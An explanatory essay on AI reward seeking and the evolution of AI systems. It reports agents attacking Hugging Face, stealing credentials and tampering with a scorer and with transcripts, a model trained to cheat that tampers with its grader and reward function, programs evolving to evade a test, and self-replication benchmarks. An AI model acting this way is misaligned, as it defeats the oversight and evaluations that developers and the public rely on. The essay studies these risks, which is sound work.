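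Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it or tamper with it. Stealing answers, which they already had, was a less important motive.

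A mixture of motives seems more likely to explain this behaviour than a single wish for reward, although it looks like the behaviour of a reward-seeker. Some agents ended their own runs or damaged their own target programs to get information for the others. In some cases they had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would reject them anyway, but others risked failing a task they might still have passed. The investigators also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

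Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even when they were tampering with their transcripts. This counts somewhat against scheming, though the investigators inferred motives largely from the agents' stated reasons, which may not be what caused their actions. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the enormous transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of the same model, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

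### An experiment on the suspected cause

Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later tested one possible cause in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. They named the model Hacker-Opus and put it in simulations of recent security incidents.

In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, tried to fetch the answers from Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another, it attacked even after reading notes by an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which is closer than cheating on a test to what Turner meant by wanting reward. Before its training in cheating, the model made no unauthorised attacks in any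 of the simulations.

That comparison makes it plausible that learning to cheat during training causes such incidents, though the researchers call their conclusion tentative. OpenAI's agents were different models with a different history, and Anthropic had deliberately trained Hacker-Opus on faulty environments.

The two Anthropic experiments also differed in how far the misbehavior spread beyond cheating. The 2025 model sabotaged research and considered malicious goals. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved whenever there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no sabotage of research, no attempts at self-preservation and no interest in reward beyond the current episode. The starting models and the training both differed, so we can't tell which was responsible, but the results show that learning to cheat doesn't always produce the same motives.

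### Where intended values carried over

The same experiments contain evidence that training can produce behaviour that holds up in new situations. The earlier version of Hacker-Opus had the same opportunities to attack as the later one and took none of them. Whatever restraint it had learned held when cheating would have helped it pass, and disappeared only after a great deal of training that rewarded cheating.

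Hacker-Opus's good behaviour when no grader was evident is harder to interpret. Its original values may have survived where training had not rewarded acting against them. But a model motivated only by reward would have had no particular reason to misbehave when misbehaviour earned nothing, so it might have behaved just as well.

Turner points out that language models trained to follow instructions on a limited set of examples then follow many other kinds of instructions. He calls this the result in AI alignment he is most thankful for, and says that getting models to behave as intended now seems much easier than he thought in 2022. The spread of misbehaviour from cheating is also partly encouraging, because a model that generalises from cheating to a dishonest character may also generalise from honest work to an honest one. The effect of permission in the 2025 study suggests that developers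 can influence which character a model learns.

A different learning method can help as well. A method called ACE, tested in *CoinRun*, kept learning in the new levels but received no information about reward there. The network trained with ACE turned back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary network stayed stuck. It had learned the intended goal even though nothing in its rewards distinguished the coin from the end of the level. This is only one game, and ACE had the advantage of seeing levels where the coin was not at the end.

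Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did not take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong copy of the METR and Redwood report, quotes one that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Most agents on the message board acted differently, and over 90% of the 533 active there during the attack quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Some of these may have held back on principle, while others had solvable tasks or never found the board, so the incident does not provide a reliable rate of good behaviour.

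Ordinary safety tests don't supply such a rate either. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal evaluations that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added to those audits a hacking task that can't be solved within the rules. An honest model should report that it can't finish the task, while a model motivated to pass has a reason to break the rules, unless it recognises the test.

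## Natural selection among AI systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems form a population on which natural selection acts directly, because people copy some systems and abandon others. He thinks selection will favour selfish ones. Comparisons of AI training with human evolution or dog breeding hold only as far as the processes are alike, but his argument doesn't depend on such a likeness.

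### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals. In his scenario, people at first check what an agent does. After the agent has gone months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and competitors who have dropped them work faster. Companies then give their agents vaguer instructions, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

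Some companies will tell their agents never to break the law, and others will tell them only to avoid getting caught. An agent under the looser rule can do everything the other agent can, as well as a few profitable things that are illegal. Hendrycks therefore expects it to win more business and other companies to copy it. He expects the same of agents that exaggerate their usefulness, or that become so entangled in a company's work that switching them off would be ruinous.

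He accepts that natural selection sometimes produces altruism, but doubts that it would make AI systems altruistic towards people. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping relatives, and an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs. Returning favours is beneficial only when the other side has something to offer, and an AI that outperformed people at everything would gain little from their help.

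Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He says an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. The spreadsheets that replaced bookkeepers were selfish by the same definition, so part of his conclusion is easier to reach than it sounds. The alarming part is his further claim that agents will deceive people and seek power because doing so helps them spread.

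He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs perform far better, but even their makers don't fully understand them. So developers gave up a useful safety property for better performance, though a system that is hard to understand isn't necessarily hostile.

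Whether rule-breaking agents win also depends on how often regulators catch them and how large the fine is. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company 5 extra units per job, and a fine costs it 400. If regulators catch one violation in 200, the expected fine is 2 units per job and the rule-breaking agent does better. If they catch one in 50, the expected fine is 8 units and the honest agent does better. Competition can therefore favour either agent, and Hendrycks's forecast depends on his expectation that competition will also weaken the safeguards.

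### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily satisfy Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Today's models do satisfy them, but in ways that limit what selection can achieve.

Companies sell many different models, and users make thousands more by adapting openly available ones. But all the running copies of one commercial model have the same weights, so selection among those copies cannot favor some weights over others. It has to act among models instead. There are far fewer models than copies, and luck matters more in a small population. For example, a good model can disappear because its developer ran out of money.

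Copies of a model's weights are exact. A new flagship model may instead start from random weights and inherit through the code, data and tests that its developers reuse, and it may also be trained on text that an older model produced. Hendrycks counts all of this as heredity, since the Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other.

Models also differ in how widely people use them and how long they last. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The model did nothing to bring this about, but users' attachment to it kept it in ChatGPT for another six months, much as Hendrycks would predict. OpenAI could still retire it, and did so in February 2026.

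### Darwinian spaces

In their reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Farmed sheep can too, so meeting the conditions does not imply that a population will seize power. Boudry and Friederich distinguish such cases from evolution in the wild using the idea of Darwinian spaces, from a 2009 book by Peter Godfrey-Smith.

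Godfrey-Smith places each population in an imaginary space according to several features that come in degrees. The paradigm cases, in which selection can build something as intricate as an eye, occupy one region, and marginal cases lie further away. The table compares the paradigm cases with AI models on five of these features.

| Dimension | Paradigm cases | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High, with occasional errors | Exact for copied weights, loose between one generation of models and the next |
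| Supply of variation | Abundant | A few large models, many adapted versions of open ones |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes in a trait mostly make small differences to fitness | Mixed, since developers can make large changes at once |
| Dependence on the individual's own features | Success comes mostly from the individual's traits | Success also depends on price, marketing and the developer's money |
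| Reproductive specialisation | Some cells reproduce for the whole body | Developers build new versions from stored weights, and most running copies leave no descendants |

Smoothness matters because selection improves designs through small changes. If nearly every small change is disastrous, a population gets stuck even when a much better design exists. Specialisation matters because it ties the success of the parts to the success of the whole. A liver cell has no descendants in the next generation, so it can't gain by competing with the rest of the body.

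Slime moulds are a marginal case of natural selection because they have no clear division between cells that reproduce and cells that don't. Empires are also marginal, because they grow at each other's expense but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich add three ways in which AI differs from the paradigm cases. Animals inherit their genes almost entirely from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from any competitor. Genetic changes are mostly small, while engineers can redesign a system from scratch. Most importantly, people direct the process. They can direct which variants arise, as when an engineer makes a change because she expects it to help, and which variants survive. Boudry and Friederich think choosing the survivors has the greater effect.

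### Selection directed from above

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately. He then described people who shape a breed unintentionally by keeping their favourite animals, and after that natural selection, in which nobody chooses. All three processes satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they favour different traits. For example, breeders have often killed dogs that bit people, so many breeds are meek.

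Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of overlooking this. They say he uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but say it is crucial to what evolves.

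Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems remain domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build when they developed GPT-5, and they had every reason to discard a version that seemed deceitful or power-hungry. GPT-4 didn't compete in the wild and make slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI systems for killing, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

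They also consider an AI that understands how people select systems and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI is already selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. An AI that redesigned itself would not be evolving blindly either, because it would choose its changes with foresight.

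Boudry and Friederich's reply shows that AI systems won't necessarily be selfish just because they undergo selection, but it doesn't show that human control makes them unselfish. People select for what they measure, and bad behavior can improve the measured result, as it did for the hens that laid more by bullying and the models that learned to cheat on faulty tests. Boudry and Friederich could answer that such failures aren't Darwinian, and they say their argument doesn't rule out other catastrophes.

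Market competition falls between selective breeding and natural selection in the wild, because many people choose but none of them controls the overall result. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that fierce competition needn't favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become very safe. But plane crashes are public, so passengers and regulators can punish the airline. Customers would have less chance to react to an AI that misled them skilfully or harmed other people.

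### Parasites and cheats in digital worlds

Experiments with evolving programs show what blind selection does to software. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) credits a system called Tierra with the first demonstration that computer programs can evolve in complex ways. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He allowed occasional copying errors and had the computer delete older or faulty programs when its memory filled up, but he set no goal for the programs and did not score them.

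Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Then programs of 45 instructions appeared that were too short to copy themselves. These parasites ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Some hosts evolved resistance. Later, other programs evolved that caused a parasite trying to use their instructions to copy the host's code instead of its own.

This supports Hendrycks's claim that selfish behaviour needs neither intention nor intelligence. But the programs in Tierra could succeed only by getting themselves copied, and nobody removed the parasites. Tierra is therefore good evidence about what happens without a breeder, but we can't infer much from it about models that a company selects.

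A later system, Avida, is closer to breeding because its programs receive extra computing time for performing logical operations chosen by the experimenter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of such surprises by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, includes an episode from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent.

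Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria found that his test had always given programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly again afterwards.

Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the ordinary ones. The programs evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time. A program that used it half the time had about an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterward. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the main population.

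Boudry and Friederich asked why we should expect deception to build up over generations when designers select against it. Ofria's programs are a small example of this happening. They started with no motives and no ability to deceive, but his test selected for programs that evaded it. However, Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it. His programs also reproduced by the thousand with random mutations, which is not how companies produce new models.

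Evolution without a set goal can produce useful abilities as well as parasites. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes simulated agents that became better at surviving in complex environments through life, death and replication alone. The simulation replicated agents by chance. The agents had no copying instructions for a neighbour to use, so parasites like those in Tierra could not arise.

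### "Evolvable AI"

"Evolvable AI", published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, is a warning from Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They use the term for AI systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, whereas in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control.

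This is nearly the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree about how close AI is to going feral.

Developers already use evolutionary methods on a small scale, for example by generating variants of a prompt and keeping the ones that work best. Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This system keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce an altered version and tests that version. Because the programs write code, an improvement can also make the next round of changes better. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which programs have offspring, and that none of the programs reproduces outside the laboratory, which makes the system a fast breeding programme.

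Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve faster than living things for two reasons. First, AI can pass on what it learns, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains. A blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles, but an agent that works out a useful trick can save it for its successors. Second, an AI could improve its own design instead of relying on random mutations.

The other reason is that an AI could borrow code. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares this to the way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. An AI could similarly work out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides it.

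Boudry and Friederich had used the same feature to argue the opposite, saying that natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages, because there is no longer a clear family tree. Even if that makes the process less Darwinian, it doesn't show that the process is less dangerous. Bacteria, for example, swap genes freely, and this helps them survive our attempts to kill them.

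The word "transition" in the paper's subtitle refers to an idea that Szathmáry developed with John Maynard Smith in 1995. A few times in the history of life, things that had reproduced separately joined into a larger unit that reproduced as a whole, as when single cells became multicellular animals. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could bring another change in what evolves and what it is made of. This is far more speculative than the claim that software can evolve.

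The three scientists want people to have complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material and change the pressures that reward deception. They don't think ordinary breeding is safe enough, because people bred animals mostly for traits such as fur colour or milk, which have little effect on whether a person can control the animal. But AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over other species.

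Boudry answers that programmers have been improving chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so resisting its owner has never helped it win. An agent that can run commands and send messages is more like Russell's coffee robot, so the chess example doesn't show how such an agent will behave.

### The dispute in PNAS

Boudry published a condensed version of his criticism, "Domesticated, not feral", in PNAS in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry answered them again on his website.

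The trio had objected that comparing AI development to domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and alter an openly available model. Hobbyists may select for amusement, platforms for engagement and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central programme, and that breeders with different aims should produce varied AI systems instead of making them all selfish. He is right that selection by many breeders is still selective breeding. But the variety among breeders is only partly reassuring, because a single group that releases a self-copying AI could cause serious trouble whatever everyone else prefers.

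Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by how they behave, and behavioural tests easily miss rare disasters. For example, if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a catastrophic failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 300 failures in a million uses.

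In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison understates the difference in stakes. A breeder could wait for a dog's behaviour to show that it was bad, because one dog could do only limited harm.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives an AI leverage over people that it could use to gain other abilities, including replication. Boudry says a language model only appears to deceive. In biology, deception helps the deceiver or its genes survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings understands nothing, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools birds. Boudry thinks a language model in use has nothing comparable at stake, because its spread doesn't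 depend on whether it fools anyone.

That is too hasty, because training can strengthen whatever led a model to fool its grader, and an AI that wins over its users may last longer, as GPT-4o did. Boudry's stronger point is that companies usually try to train deception away once they discover it. But this selects only against the deception they detect, which leaves the problem Ofria had.

The trio also appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that banning a technology has downsides too, and cites opposition to nuclear energy and to Golden Rice, a crop with added vitamin A. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, the case that matters most here. In practice, then, they disagree about how strictly to regulate everything short of that.

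### Drug resistance and weeds that look like crops

People trying to eliminate an organism have often made it harder to eliminate. Bacteria used toxins against each other, and resisted them, long before medicine existed. *Emerging pathogen evolution* explains that heavy use of antibiotics in hospitals and farming increased this resistance, and that some ways of giving the drugs that seemed likely to prevent it made it worse.

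Farmers have had the same trouble with weeds. For centuries, farmers in Asia weeded rice fields by hand, pulling up whatever didn't look like rice. They wanted to get rid of barnyard grass, but their weeding selected for grass they would mistake for rice. Some barnyard grass now grows upright like young rice and has similar colouring. In a 2019 genetic study, Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues dated the origin of one such form in China to about a thousand years ago.

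These farmers chose which plants died but didn't control which plants bred, so the case falls between domestication and evolution in the wild. It resembles an authority trying to delete rogue copies of an AI more closely than either of those does. Müller and his co-authors warn in their original paper that any attempt to control an evolving AI will select for ways around the control "unless 100% efficient".

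That condition is stricter than it needs to be. Vaccination never reached everybody, yet it helped eradicate smallpox. Suppose each rogue copy of an AI makes three new copies a week and then stops running, and defenders delete 90% of the new ones. Each copy then leaves 0.3 successors on average, so the population shrinks. If it starts at 1,000, the rogue copies will make about 4,300 new ones before they die out. If one new copy in a million can evade deletion, the chance that such a copy ever appears is about 0.4%. But if defenders start when there are already 10 million copies, about 43 such copies will appear on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why an imperfect measure is more likely to work if people act early.

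Killing as many bacteria as possible isn't always the best treatment either. In the lab, *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* compared populations of *E. coli* that contained only resistant bacteria with populations that also contained as many drug-sensitive ones as possible. Competition from the sensitive bacteria kept the resistant ones under control for significantly longer. This worked only when the experimenters tolerated a fairly high total number of bacteria, and it delayed the failure of treatment but did not provide a cure.

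Boudry likewise hopes that domesticated AI systems will help contain feral ones. He thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice, and would then be very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

Neither comparison is as reassuring as he suggests. In their paper, he and Friederich classed most computer viruses as barely Darwinian because they don't vary, so decades of coping with them are weak evidence that we could cope with software that evolves. Parasites sometimes wipe out a host species when they can live on another. A 2019 study by Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the chytrid fungus, which infects many kinds of amphibian, to the probable extinction of 90 species. A feral AI would have something in common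 with a single-host parasite only if it still needed people, for example to run its power stations.

A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. A feral AI might also start out fairly docile, unless someone had built it to attack. How long it stayed docile would depend on whether docility helped or hindered its copying.

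### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covers the main abilities an AI would need to spread by itself. These abilities include obtaining computing power, copying its own weights and keeping the copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 groups.

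That is a generous standard, since a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted.

The institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models in 2025. It added that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate, and that an attempt was unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. The tests measured simplified steps in a controlled environment, and a model must complete all the steps to spread. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of five independent steps, for example, would complete all five only about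 8% of the time. But these figures are for 2025 models and probably understate what newer ones can do.

Müller and colleagues cite a more alarming 2025 study by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without explicit instructions to do so. But Pan's team had put each system on a machine where it could access its own files, whereas companies keep the weights of their leading models on guarded servers. According to Müller and colleagues, a 2026 paper found that models could also make unauthorised copies of themselves by breaking into other machines.

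Copying alone doesn't make a system evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose that regulators check an AI system, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some way to produce variants, such as rewriting its own instructions.
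- Something favours some variants over others, such as a benchmark, popularity with users or the ability to evade detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

Many ordinary AI agents already have some of these properties. They save notes, rewrite their own instructions and use the internet, and their developers keep the versions that score best. Rana and Singh would therefore require developers of powerful agents to record which version came from which, and would forbid agents from renting computing power or releasing themselves without supervision. The British tests mainly cover copying and access to computers, and can't show whether a population of copies would vary, pass on its variations and adapt to people's attempts to remove it.
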